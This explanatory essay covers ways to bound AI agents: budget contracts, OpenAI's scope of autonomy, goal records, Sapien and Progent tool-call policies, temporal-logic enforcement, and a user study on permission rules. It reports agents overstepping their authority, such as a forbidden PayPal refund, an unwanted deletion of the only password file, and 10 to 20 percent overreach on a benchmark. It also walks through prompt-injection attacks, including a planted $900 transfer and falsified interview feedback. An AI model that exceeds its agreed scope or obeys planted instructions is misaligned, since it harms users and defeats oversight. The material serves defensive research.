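A completion condition defines when an agent may stop, but an agent that can't meet it may keep trying at the user's expense. In late 2025, two agents in an engineering team's four-agent research system got stuck asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) retells this case and proposes giving each assignment a contract with fixed limits. If the spending was steady, a $500 limit would have stopped the agents within three hours. OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave include a related idea, the scope of autonomy.

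### A contract for one code review

Contracts between programs date back to 1980, when the Contract Net Protocol let programs bid for tasks. Ye and Tan's contract instead limits the resources an agent may consume while doing a task. It has seven parts, written C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ). The table fills them in for an agent that reviews a proposed code change. The input and output follow Ye and Tan's example, and most of the other entries are illustrative.

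| Part | Entry in this contract |
|---|---|
| Input (I) | The repository's name and the number of the proposed change |
| Output (O) | A summary, a list of issues and a yes-or-no approval, with at least 80 percent of issues correctly identified |
| Skills (S) | Reading files and running tests |
| Resource budget (R) | 30,000 tokens and 10 test runs |
| Time (T) | Start at 9:00, duration 15 minutes |
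| Success criteria (Φ) | Review submitted (weight 0.5), tests run (0.3), line number for every issue (0.2); the weights of the criteria met must total at least 0.8 |
| Termination conditions (Ψ) | A budget or the time runs out, the user cancels, or an error makes it impossible to continue |

At 9:00 the harness activates the contract and starts counting tokens. The agent's first request to the model uses 8,000 tokens, the second 9,000 and the third 10,000. The total is now 27,000, or 90 percent of the 30,000-token budget, and the harness can include this in the next prompt so that the agent wraps up. Because 3,000 tokens remain, the harness allows a fourth request. The model reasons at length about a difficult function and uses 12,000 tokens, which brings the total to 39,000. The harness then blocks a fifth request and marks the contract as violated.

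It would have marked the contract as expired if time had run out, terminated if the user had cancelled, and fulfilled if the agent had met the success criteria within every limit. A finished review in the fourth response would therefore still count as a violation, even though the user might be glad to have it.

The agent could exceed its token budget because the harness gets a request's token count only after the model has finished. If the agent makes one request at a time, it can exceed the budget by at most the number of tokens the last request used. Capping response length reduces the excess. The harness could prevent any excess by refusing requests whose input and longest possible response would not fit in the remaining budget, but some runs would then stop with usable tokens left.

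Because the criteria are weighted, an agent can miss a minor one and still pass. A review without line numbers, for example, scores 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, which is enough. Prohibitions therefore don't belong among the success criteria, since an agent could breach one and make up the score elsewhere. If the agent must never merge the change into the project, the developer should leave the merge tool out of its skills.

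When an agent delegates work to other agents, Ye and Tan require that the workers' combined budgets not exceed the delegating agent's budget. An agent with 100,000 tokens might keep 10,000 in reserve and give three workers 30,000 each. If one worker finishes after using 20,000, the remaining 10,000 return to a shared pool.

### What the contracts changed

Ye and Tan tested their contracts on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, small models from 2025. In the main experiment, one agent wrote Python code and a second ran tests on it, then approved it or asked for a revision. The pair attempted each of 70 programming problems twice. With a contract, they had 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds, and their prompts showed how much they had used. Without one, they had no token limit and up to six rounds.

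The contract cut average token use by 90 percent, from 34,606 to 3,461. The agents solved 37 of the 70 problems with the contract and 42 without it. This difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real loss.

The 50,000-token limit can't have caused the reduction in token use, because no contracted run reached it. A single run that did would have made the variance among those runs about three times what Ye and Tan report. The reduction must have come from the other limits or from the prompts about the budget, but Ye and Tan changed all of these together. Without a contract, the standard deviation was more than twice the average, so a few very long runs accounted for many of the tokens used. A limit on rounds might have stopped most of them, and all eight agent frameworks in Ye and Tan's comparison already offer one.

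In a second experiment, three agents worked in sequence to research, analyze and report on 50 topics. The workers' budgets never added up to more than the parent's, as expected when a program checks the sum before handing them out. In one trial that did test enforcement, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the harness stopped it, the same kind of overshoot as in the code review. The quality of the reports varied less under contract by a factor of 26.7, but this came mostly from one disastrous run without a contract. Excluding that run reduces the factor to 1.4.

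Contracts can also prevent an agent from running without ever submitting its work. In 24 tasks that involved writing urgent crisis messages, one agent without a quality threshold or a limit on rounds kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it. Agents with both limits used 23 percent fewer tokens than agents without them, with no significant difference in quality.

The last experiment varied how much time and reasoning a model had for 50 logic puzzles. It solved 70 percent with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit, and 86 percent with medium reasoning and 90 seconds. Ye and Tan present this as a trade-off between quality and resources, but 26 percent of the short runs timed out, compared with 10 percent of the long ones. If timeouts counted as failures, about 95 percent of the answers that arrived in time were correct in both settings. The short deadline may therefore have mattered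 more than the lack of reasoning, although the puzzles that timed out were probably the hardest.

### OpenAI's scope of autonomy

According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI added the scope of autonomy to its rules in September 2025 and compared it to the scope of work that a consultant agrees with a client. The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that contains these rules, explains it in detail. A scope defines which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the agent must pause for clarification or approval. Side effects include the time and money the agent spends and the data it needs. Every scope must also have a shutdown timer, after which the agent must stop acting until the user confirms a new scope.

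In the document's main example, a user asks for a business trip to London from March 15 to 18, with a hotel near Canary Wharf, and tells the model to book everything. Before booking, the model summarizes its plan to look for nonstop flights, reserve three nights, arrange local transport, spend no more than $4,000 from the user's saved travel account and finish within 24 hours. The model proposes the budget and deadline, which the user never mentioned. The user then only has to correct what is wrong, which is easier than writing a seven-part contract from scratch.

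Once the user agrees to a scope, the agent must stay within it, even if exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest. If a much better itinerary costs $4,100, the agent has to ask first. Only the original user or developer can approve a change. OpenAI also warns against scopes so narrow that the agent keeps asking about trivial steps, because users then learn to approve everything automatically.

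Agents that take over part of the work must operate under the same scope. For money, this requires something like Ye and Tan's condition on budgets, because three agents that each received a copy of the $4,000 limit could spend $12,000 without any of them exceeding it.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the new version keeps the $4,000 budget and 24-hour limit in the London trip example, and still bars the agent from exceeding its scope even to serve the user's interest. The article confirms the time limit in that example, but not the general rule that every scope must have a shutdown timer.

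The revision also moved the rule to control and communicate side effects from root level, where nobody can override it in a conversation, to user level, where the user can explicitly set it aside. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi regrets this change but relays an assessment by Claude Opus that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. A rule that remains at root level requires the model to treat its side effects as real by default, even in what looks like a test.

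### Counting and training

A harness can enforce a contract's token budget without the model's cooperation by sending no more requests. The Model Spec, by contrast, describes behavior that OpenAI trains its models to show, so it can't prevent the booking if a model decides that a $4,300 trip is close enough. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes. GPT-5.6 Sol, released ten months after OpenAI added the scope of autonomy, still overreached in 10 to 20 percent of runs in AuthorizationBench. That benchmark tests the rule only indirectly, because it deliberately put pressure on the agents and did not start from an agreed written scope.

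Each proposal combines limits that software can enforce with limits that depend on the model. Ye and Tan's agents are told in prompts how much budget remains, which works only if the model cooperates, and Ye and Tan cite evidence that models often exceed a tight token budget stated in a prompt. OpenAI recommends storing each scope as a record, partly so that the platform can enforce it. The record has fields for the allowed tools, the latest time, the maximum cost and limits on particular tools, plus free text for anything else. A program can check the time and the cost, and a payment card with a $4,000 limit would enforce the London budget whatever the model decided, but a model still has to interpret the free text.

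Stopping an agent abruptly can leave a task half done, as when it runs out of time after booking a user's flights but before booking the hotel. Ye and Tan's termination conditions end the run but don't repair the unfinished work. Under the Model Spec, the agent should prepare for this before it does anything irreversible, for instance by making a backup, doing a trial run, or recording what it has done and how to undo it. A harness can't do all of this alone, because a sensible backup for one task may not suit another.

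### When the goal lapses before the budget

A goal can lapse while the agent still has time and money left. In the vendor run, the finance director withdrew an approval at 9:20, and the agent emailed the vendor at 9:35. A token budget would have prevented the email only if it had happened to run out in those fifteen minutes.

Shen's argument about identical contexts also covers models that act partly at random. Suppose the model receives the same text whether or not the approval still stands, and sends the email with probability p. It then wrongly holds back the email with probability 1 − p when the approval stands, and wrongly sends it with probability p when the approval has been withdrawn. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50 percent or higher. More careful wording or a better model can shift errors from one case to the other but can't reduce the total. To reduce the total,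 the agent needs information that differs between the two cases.

Shen therefore wants the harness to store goals with more than their wording. Each goal should have an owner, its constraints, the conditions under which it remains valid, and a log of changes. Facts the agent relies on should carry their source, their time and a mark if something newer has replaced them, and planned actions should have a time for review or expiry. For one of the thirty vendors, the record might look like this:

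| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Email the renewal to this vendor |
| Owner | Office manager |
| Valid while | The finance director's approval stands |
| Evidence | Approval list, read at 9:08 |
| Review | By 9:30 |
| Changes | 9:20: finance director withdrew approval |

In Shen's design, the agent reads this record before choosing its next step, then decides whether to continue, revise the goal or refer it to a person. In this case, it would find that the condition no longer holds and would not send the email.

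The owner field names the person who can change or cancel the goal. Without it, an agent that reads "the renewal is cancelled" in an email can't tell whether the sender had the authority to do that. The finance director doesn't own the goal, but it depends on her approval, so the record has to name her too. The log helps whoever continues the work later, including a newer model. Shen warns that a new model may interpret an unchanged record differently, for example by trusting its own prior knowledge over a stored fact. So the harness and the model also need fixed rules about which source prevails in a conflict.

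If the finance director announces the withdrawal in an email and no person or program logs it, the two cases look identical again. The review time is a partial safeguard because it makes the agent recheck the approval by 9:30, even if nobody has reported a change. The agent would then discover the withdrawal before 9:35, whereas a review time of 10:00 would have been too late.

Checking thirty approvals every ten minutes takes 180 checks an hour. Checking each approval immediately before sending its email takes only thirty checks in total and leaves only seconds between the check and the email. A review just before the action therefore suits emails and other single steps that the agent can't undo. An expiry time suits a standing goal such as monitoring prices, which might otherwise continue long after anyone wanted it. Shen's paper argues for such records but leaves experiments to later work,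 so it is not yet clear how reliably a model would act on them.

### Side effects that no program can count

A harness can limit tokens, minutes, dollars, tool calls and emails because it can count them. But an agent can stay within all these limits and still do something the user would have refused. In the vendor run, the mistaken email was one of thirty, so a limit of thirty emails would have allowed it.

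In one example in the revised Model Spec, a user tells the model to get a $150 flight change fee cancelled by any means, and customer service explains that only bereaved travelers qualify for an exception. Inventing a death in the family would cost nothing and take a few seconds. According to Clubic, the model must not lie, and must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. In another example, the user lets the model pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, but the model must still stop in a case involving the supplier's bank details. The amount alone can't show whether a payment is safe, because a $900 invoice with a new account number could be fraudulent.

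A spending limit also leaves open whether the agent may spend at all. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* advises users of OpenAI's dots, assistants that work between conversations, to state that a budget is not permission to buy. Someone who sets a $100 budget for a coffee maker may want only a comparison of models. A contract would need to cover this separately, for example by leaving the purchase tool out of the agent's skills.

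Because nobody can list every unacceptable side effect in advance, OpenAI asks the model to prefer actions that it can easily reverse. In one example, a user asks the model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete six months of promotional email. In the recommended reply, the model offers to show the user a list before unsubscribing and to archive the messages instead of deleting them. The model still has to guess which messages the user wants to keep, but the user can easily recover any that it archives by mistake.

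A developer could turn part of this preference into a numerical limit, for example by allowing five permanent deletions before a person has to review the run. That would limit the damage from an excessive cleanup, but it counts every file the same. In the folder that Claude Code emptied in Qu and colleagues' test, one of the five files was the only copy of a live system's passwords.

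## Turning a request into rules that a program enforces

A limit on spending or deletions stays the same across tasks, but whether an action is acceptable often depends on the task. Suppose an agent can read a user's email and send money from her bank account. It has to send money if she asks it to refund a friend, but if she asks it to summarize her inbox, any payment is a mistake or a theft. A policy is a set of machine-readable rules that a program outside the model applies to tool calls. A fixed policy for this agent must either allow payments, which leaves her account exposed while the agent reads email from strangers, or forbid them, which makes refunds impossible.

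*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst that writes a new policy for each request. A language model translates the request into rules, and ordinary software checks every tool call the agent proposes against those rules. The policies are contextual (they depend on the task) and stateful (what the agent may do next depends on what it has already done and learned).

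The rules are meant to stop tool calls that depart from what the user intended. An agent might make such a call because it misread the request, improvised a workaround, or obeyed an instruction that an attacker planted in an email or web page (prompt injection). The program checks only the call, so it doesn't have to determine the cause.

### One refund under three policies

The researchers' main example is the request "refund the person who sent me money last week." The agent has to look through the transactions to find the sender and the amount, then send that amount back. The table compares three policies for this task (the $200 cap is only an illustration).

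| Policy | Rule | What a misbehaving agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed tools | The agent may list transactions and send money | Send any amount to anyone |
| Limits on arguments | The agent may also send no more than $200 | Send $200 to a stranger |
| Stateful rule | The agent must first list the transactions, and may then pay only a sender, and only an amount, found in last week's transactions | Make a payment that matches last week's records but not the request |

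The list of allowed tools stops the agent from sending email, which the task doesn't require, but it leaves the money unprotected. Limits on the arguments (the values in a tool call, such as the recipient and the amount) would be enough if the user had named the person and the sum. But she only described them, and the agent learns the details after the policy is set.

A stateful rule can refer to a result that the agent has yet to obtain. In Sapien's notation, the refund policy could look like this:

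```
list_transactions@history .
send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(is_sender), amount=PREDICATE(is_amount))
```

The dot means "then," and `@history` stores the list of transactions under a name. The policy-writing model also writes the two predicates, which are short Python functions. One checks whether the proposed recipient is among last week's senders, and the other checks for the proposed amount.

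Suppose Dana sent the user $40 last week, and the description of an older transaction contains a planted instruction to send $900 to a stranger. A run could then go as follows:

| Proposed call | Sapien's response |
|---|---|
| Send $40 to Dana | Refuses, because the agent hasn't listed the transactions yet |
| List the transactions | Allows the call and stores the result |
| Send $900 to the stranger | Refuses, because neither the recipient nor the amount is in last week's transactions |
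| Send $40 to Dana | Allows the call |
| Send $40 to Dana again | Refuses, because the policy permits only one payment |

The rule still has a gap because Sapien's notation tests each argument separately, so it can't directly require that the recipient and the amount come from the same transaction. If an attacker had sent the user $1 last week, a hijacked agent could send the attacker Dana's $40. A more careful policy could refuse any payment when last week's transactions include more than one sender, since the user's request is unclear in that case anyway.

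### A pattern of permitted calls

Sapien's language builds on regular expressions, which programmers normally use to describe patterns in text. Here the pattern describes a sequence of tool calls, and Sapien forbids anything that doesn't fit it.

| Element | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Permits one call after another | Read the inbox, then send an email |
| Choice | Permits one of several calls | Read the inbox or the calendar |
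| Repetition | Permits a call any number of times | Search the web as often as necessary |
| Interleaving | Lets the agent mix the steps of two subtasks, keeping each in order | Answer an email while researching a post |
| Bound variable | Stores a result for later rules | Forward only an Acme email that the agent has read |
| Deferred part | Leaves a gap to fill during the run | Do the tasks on a list that the agent has yet to fetch |
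| Question to a model | Asks for a yes-or-no judgment about particular text | Does this email faithfully summarize the document? |

Interleaving keeps policies short. The steps of two independent five-step subtasks can mix in 252 orders, and a policy without interleaving would have to cover each one explicitly.

Deferred parts are for requests such as "Do the tasks on my TODO list," where the tools needed are unknown until the list is read. A complete policy written at the start would have to permit every tool. Sapien first permits only the call that fetches the list, then gives the text to the policy writer, which writes rules for the tasks it finds. If the tasks are to forward Acme's invoice to accounting and email Alice a summary of some notes, the new rules permit one forwarded message and one email, each to a fixed recipient.

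Code can check that the email goes to Alice, but not that the summary is faithful. The policy can have another model check this, given only the notes and the proposed email. An instruction planted in the notes might cause that model to approve an unfaithful summary, but the attacker would gain little because the other rules would still limit the agent to a single email to Alice.

### How Sapien follows a run

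Sapien converts the pattern into an automaton, which is a set of states connected by arrows. Each state marks a point of progress, and each arrow is a permitted call. The refund policy has three states: nothing done, transactions listed, and money sent. No arrow leads out of the last state, so Sapien blocks the second payment to Dana.

Sometimes the software can't immediately tell which part of the policy a call belongs to. In one of the researchers' examples, the agent has to forward Acme's invoice to accounting and reply to a question from Bob. For each subtask, the policy permits one inbox search and then one action on a message from that search.

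1. The agent searches for "Bob." The policy doesn't fix the search terms, so this could be the search for either subtask, and Sapien records both possibilities.
2. The agent searches for "Acme." Sapien now has two possible histories, which assign the two searches to the subtasks in opposite ways.
3. The agent asks to forward message 9. The policy permits this only if the search for the invoice subtask returned an Acme invoice with that number. One history satisfies the condition, so Sapien allows the call and discards the other.
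4. The agent asks to reply to message 7. Sapien checks this against the search for "Bob," the only one that can still belong to the reply.

If no remaining history permits a call, Sapien blocks it and shows the agent which argument failed and the code of the test. The agent also sees the whole policy from the start, which helps it plan. The software would continue to enforce the policy even if compaction removed it from the agent's context, as may have happened to Summer Yue's rule.

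In the vendor run, a policy could have forced the agent to check each vendor's approval immediately before emailing them, and to send the email only if the approval was still in effect. But the office manager asked only that the agent email each vendor "after confirming approval." A policy writer could just as reasonably have let the agent look up all thirty approvals first, and that policy would have allowed the mistaken email.

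### Why the policy writer sees so little

The model that writes the initial policy receives only the user's request and the tool documentation, not emails, web pages or transactions, because language models can't reliably resist instructions planted in such data. An attacker who could influence the policy could authorize the attack in advance. Writing a policy is also a smaller job than carrying out the task, and it doesn't involve a long series of results that could mislead the model.

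Sapien does use untrusted data later, for example when it compares a proposed payment with the list of transactions. An attacker can try to supply data that passes the test, as with the $1 transfer, but can't change the test.

Deferred parts are an exception, because the policy writer has to read outside material to handle them. Tiffany and colleagues reason that a user who tells the agent to follow a TODO list has made the list part of her request, and that anyone who can edit the list could simply add a malicious task. This argument is convincing when only the user can edit the list. If other people can edit it, they can also shape the agent's permissions.

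The isolation also causes errors, because the policy writer has to guess what the data looks like. In one test, the user asked about the "London Luxury Hotel," which the database listed as "London Luxury." The policy required the longer name, so Sapien blocked the correct call. Other policies failed because they left out a tool that the agent needed to look something up.

### What the rules cost

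The researchers tested Sapien with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. In each run, the same model wrote the policy and did the task. They used two benchmarks, AgentDojo, which has 97 short tasks involving office work, chat, travel and banking, and Toolathlon, which has 108 longer tasks that draw on 32 applications and more than 600 tools.

On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed between one and five fewer tasks than agents with no policy, depending on the model. The researchers ran the full Toolathlon only with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the agent with Sapien came within 4 percent of the unconstrained agent's success rate. To save money, they gave the other models a random sample of 20 tasks. Across all four models, agents completed 43 of 80 runs on this sample with Sapien and 45 without it. The loss seems small, though 80 runs are too few to measure it precisely.

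On Toolathlon, a simple list of allowed tools usually did worse than Sapien and never did better. Such a list permits a tool for every purpose or for none, so the model that writes it tends to leave out dangerous tools. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to carry out several jobs that had arrived by email. The model left out the email tool because it could leak data, and the task failed when one of the jobs required a reply. Sapien waited to decide until it had read the jobs, then permitted an email only to the person who had sent them.

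When Sapien refused a call on Toolathlon, the agent usually found a permitted alternative, 84 percent of the time within one retry. Refusals on AgentDojo were rare (54 across 388 runs) but harder to recover from. They mostly blocked the one action the task depended on, such as updating a payment, so the agent had no alternative. Of the 20 runs with a refusal, 11 failed.

The larger drawback is the added time. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without a policy. On AgentDojo, the average ranged from 12 to 62 seconds without a policy and from 66 to 144 with one, depending on the model. Most of the added time goes into writing the policy, since an ordinary rule check takes less than a millisecond. A delay of two or three minutes at the start hardly matters for a run that lasts hours.

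### What "ruled out" means

In most security tests, researchers plant malicious instructions and count how often the agent follows them. The result depends on both the policy and how well the model resists. To measure the policy alone, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, then checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They also assumed that every model judge would return yes, and that a deferred part would permit everything if the attacker could have influenced the text it depends on.

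For each attack, a program first checked whether the policy forbade a tool the attack required. On AgentDojo, which includes a known solution for each attack, it also checked whether the policy would allow that solution. Another model then searched for a permitted route to the goal, and the researchers judged any remaining cases by hand. "Ruled out" is therefore a strong claim, but for some attacks it depends on human judgment rather than proof.

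| Test | Attacks per model | Ruled out by a list of allowed tools | Ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |
| Toolathlon, all tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The two benchmarks differ so much because the attackers have different goals. On AgentDojo, attacks often need a tool that the user's task doesn't, so even a list of allowed tools stops most of them. Toolathlon has no attacks of its own, so the researchers wrote some that use the same tools and data as the task. In one, the agent has to compile interview feedback, and the attacker wants it to change a candidate's rejection to a strong recommendation to hire. The agent must write the feedback file to do its job, and rules about tools and file locations can't distinguish a true report from a false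 one.

On both benchmarks, more than 80 percent of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out depended on the meaning of a text in this way. A monitor that reads the whole run might catch some of them. Another 16 percent on Toolathlon succeeded because the policy was looser than necessary, for instance because it named a folder when it could have named a single file. On AgentDojo, 36 percent of the successful attacks had the same goal of making the agent output a certain sentence. This needs no tool call, so Sapien can't prevent it.

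The method underestimates the agent's resistance to attack, since real models resist many attacks without help. But it assumes the policy writer is completely trustworthy as long as the writer sees no contaminated text.

The figures are also about attackers, but AuthorizationBench showed that agents often overreach without one. A rule that forbids a certain call blocks it whether or not the agent has been hijacked. In the forum task, for example, a policy that let the agent read posts but not write them would have blocked the unauthorized reply. Sapien might therefore prevent a lot of ordinary overreach, but Tiffany and colleagues did not test this.

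### The software enforces the request as written

A vague request produces a permissive policy. If the user writes "handle my inbox," nearly any action on email might be what she wants, so Sapien permits nearly all of them. If she writes "reply to Bob" and has messages from two Bobs, the agent can answer either. For the folder cleanup in Qu and colleagues' test, a policy would probably let the agent delete every file, including the only copy of the passwords. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version could detect vague requests and ask the user what she means before it writes the policy.

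When a user misstates a request, the resulting policy can be precise and still wrong. If the user names the wrong file to delete, Sapien allows the deletion because the request covers it. A separate confirmation step could catch this mistake. Users could also write standing rules that add limits a particular request doesn't mention.

The policy writer can misread a clear request too, and no person reviews the resulting policy. In the evaluation, the same model wrote the policy and did the task, so it could easily have misread the request the same way both times. Vaughan raised a similar objection to Codex's `/goal` command.

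Sapien enforces safety properties but not liveness properties, so nothing makes the agent finish. If a planted message leads the agent to give up, the agent makes no forbidden call for the software to refuse. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a similar system that treats ending the run as another tool call and blocks it while the task is incomplete, although this can't help an agent that is stuck.

Sapien also depends on narrow tools. The arguments of a `send_money` call show what it will do, but a `run_python` call can contain any program, and a simple test can't determine what that program will do. The researchers disabled Toolathlon's general Python tool for every agent and made Sapien restrict which terminal commands its agents could run. Coding agents do much of their work through a terminal, so these results may not carry over to them.

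### Progent: one call at a time

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses simpler rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool depending on the arguments. After a tool call, a language model can propose a new policy based on what the agent has learned. The model may have read planted instructions by then, so a solver, a program that settles logical questions, checks whether the new policy permits any call that the old one did not. Progent automatically applies a policy that only removes permissions, but one that adds any needs approval, either from a person or by a rule set in advance.

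For the refund, Progent might at first permit only the call that lists transactions. After the agent had read them, the model would propose allowing a $40 payment to Dana, and the user could see that exact payment before approving it, which Sapien's automatic check doesn't allow. But a rule that checks each call separately would let the agent pay Dana twice unless an update withdrew the permission after the first payment.

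With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, even when it approved every expansion automatically. This figure can't be compared with Sapien's, because it counts attacks that succeeded against a particular model rather than those the policy would have permitted. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of updates needed approval.

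### Rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic is another way to write rules about a run. It adds operators such as "always," "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), it has become the dominant language for specifying what agents may do. The survey gives the example **G**(¬auth ⇒ ¬access), where **G** means "always." This formula forbids access to data at any step where the agent isn't authenticated. A rule in *Soteria* (2026) requires the agent to look up a reservation before canceling it. Software can enforce such rules much as Sapien does. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) also converts them into automata that block forbidden calls.

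Under temporal rules, an agent can usually take any action that no rule forbids, whereas a Sapien policy blocks every action it doesn't permit. Temporal rules therefore suit a company with a few requirements that apply to every task, such as identifying a customer before discussing an order. They are less suitable for confining an agent to a single request, because someone would have to write rules against everything the request didn't include.

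Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested such rules in simulated customer service. In one case, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account. The agent's system prompt included the store's policy, which allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the PayPal refund anyway. With the researchers' system, Agent-C, the model refused and passed the case to a person.

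In every run with Agent-C, the agent followed the formal rules, as the design guarantees. Enforcing the rules didn't hinder ordinary retail tasks. Claude completed 80.5 percent of them within the rules, compared with 76.5 percent without enforcement.

The formal rules can still differ from the policy they represent. In Agent-C's version of the refund rule, the payment method must match the original or have "gift_card" in its name. On its own, this rule would permit a refund to someone else's gift card, so it is safe only if the refund tool checks who owns the card. The researchers wrote the rule by hand and describe it as a faithful translation.

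Language models make similar mistakes. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) asked six models to translate each of 15 requirements from real software documents five times. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63 percent for GPT-5 mini to 83 percent for GPT-5.2. One short requirement stated that the person who started a call could talk while others could only listen. The models translated it correctly just 27 percent of the time, often leaving out one side of the rule.

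They did worst, at 17 percent, on a requirement that allowed manual override except under two conditions. A typical wrong answer was a plausible formula that allowed override when neither condition held but didn't forbid it when either did. In the same way, the agent instruction "Email the vendors, except those under legal review" might become "if a vendor is not under legal review, the agent may email it," which would not stop the agent from emailing the vendors under review.

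A syntax check won't find such errors. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a system built for this kind of translation produced well-formed formulas 93.7 percent of the time, but only 27.8 percent of its output had the intended meaning. General models did worse on the same test, though those tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

Clear written policies may be easier to translate into rules. When Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules from the store's policy document, a small agent completed the same share of tasks as it did with the handwritten rules. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend that developers who don't know temporal logic check each formula against a plain-language explanation and a timeline. An office manager could similarly check the rules against examples, such as whether they would let the agent email a vendor under legal review.

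## Standing permission rules, tested on 113 people

Systems such as Sapien and Agent-C need someone to write precise rules, which the user may never see. Many products instead let users set simpler permission rules. Each is a standing choice to let the agent always take one kind of action, require it to ask first, or forbid the action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether such rules help people without a software background keep an agent to its task. Participants who set rules in advance stopped less overreach than participants who decided on every action as it came up.

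The result matters because the existing choices are poor. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control. According to Yan's summary of the findings, users often must either approve actions one by one or trust an automated reviewer whose decisions they can't follow.

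### One simulated day

Each participant supervised the same assistant through a scripted day, in which it sorted the user's inbox and calendar, got her to the airport and finished her travel plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for these tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven overreached, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. The simulation used no real accounts or money.

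Yan compared three designs:

- **Approval of each action.** The participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review.** Claude Sonnet 5 had judged each action before the study began. Eight ran automatically, and the participant decided on the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach.
- **Standing rules.** Before the day began, the participant chose "Do it automatically," "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, had none of these consequences and ran automatically.

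Whenever a prompt appeared, it described the action in the same plain language in all three designs. These are the averages:

| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most of the required actions went ahead in every design, so participants did not get the better results by refusing everything.

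The rules reduced the number of prompts, but setting them took time. Overall, they saved about 13 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yan expects a larger saving over longer use, because people set the rules only once. Participants reported a strong sense of control in all three designs, so their sense of control did not indicate how much overreach they had stopped.

### Why the rules blocked so little

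The 35 participants with standing rules set 140 rules, and 114 of those were "ask." Sixteen participants chose "ask" for all four consequences. People who choose "ask" decide nothing in advance, although the option looks like a cautious compromise between "allow" and "never."

These participants faced 245 overreach actions, seven each. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules prompted participants about the remaining 199, and they approved 133. So participants had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. The table shows how often participants in each design said yes when a prompt appeared.

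| Overreach action | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
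| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Differences in who saw the prompts could explain part of the gap, but not all of it. Someone who had chosen "never" for private data received no prompt about her messages, so the more permissive participants were left to answer. But even with all 46 actions that never reached a prompt counted as refusals, participants with standing rules approved 54 percent of the overreach, compared with 40 percent for those who decided on each action separately.

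Fatigue doesn't explain it either, since the people who answered the most prompts approved the smallest share of them. Perhaps a stream of ordinary steps made the odd ones stand out, or perhaps people assumed their rules had already filtered out anything serious. We can't distinguish these possibilities with Yan's design.

It is also debatable whether an approved action is still overreach. Yan counts an action as overreach if the assigned tasks did not require it, but a user who knowingly says yes to travel insurance has authorized it. The call to the airport, which nearly everyone approved, looks more like a welcome suggestion than a failure of control. Some other approvals are harder to defend because they conflict with what participants said before the simulated day. For 56 of the overreach actions that later reached them under an "ask" rule, participants had said the assistant should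 never do something similar, yet they approved 24 of them.

### Would firmer rules have worked?

Participants wrote so few firm rules that the study gives little evidence of how well such rules protect people. Yan's counts allow a rough estimate for private data, where both actions were overreach and no task required access. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never." If all 35 had, and nothing else had changed, standing rules would have blocked 54 percent of the overreach, about as much as automated review, without stopping any required action.

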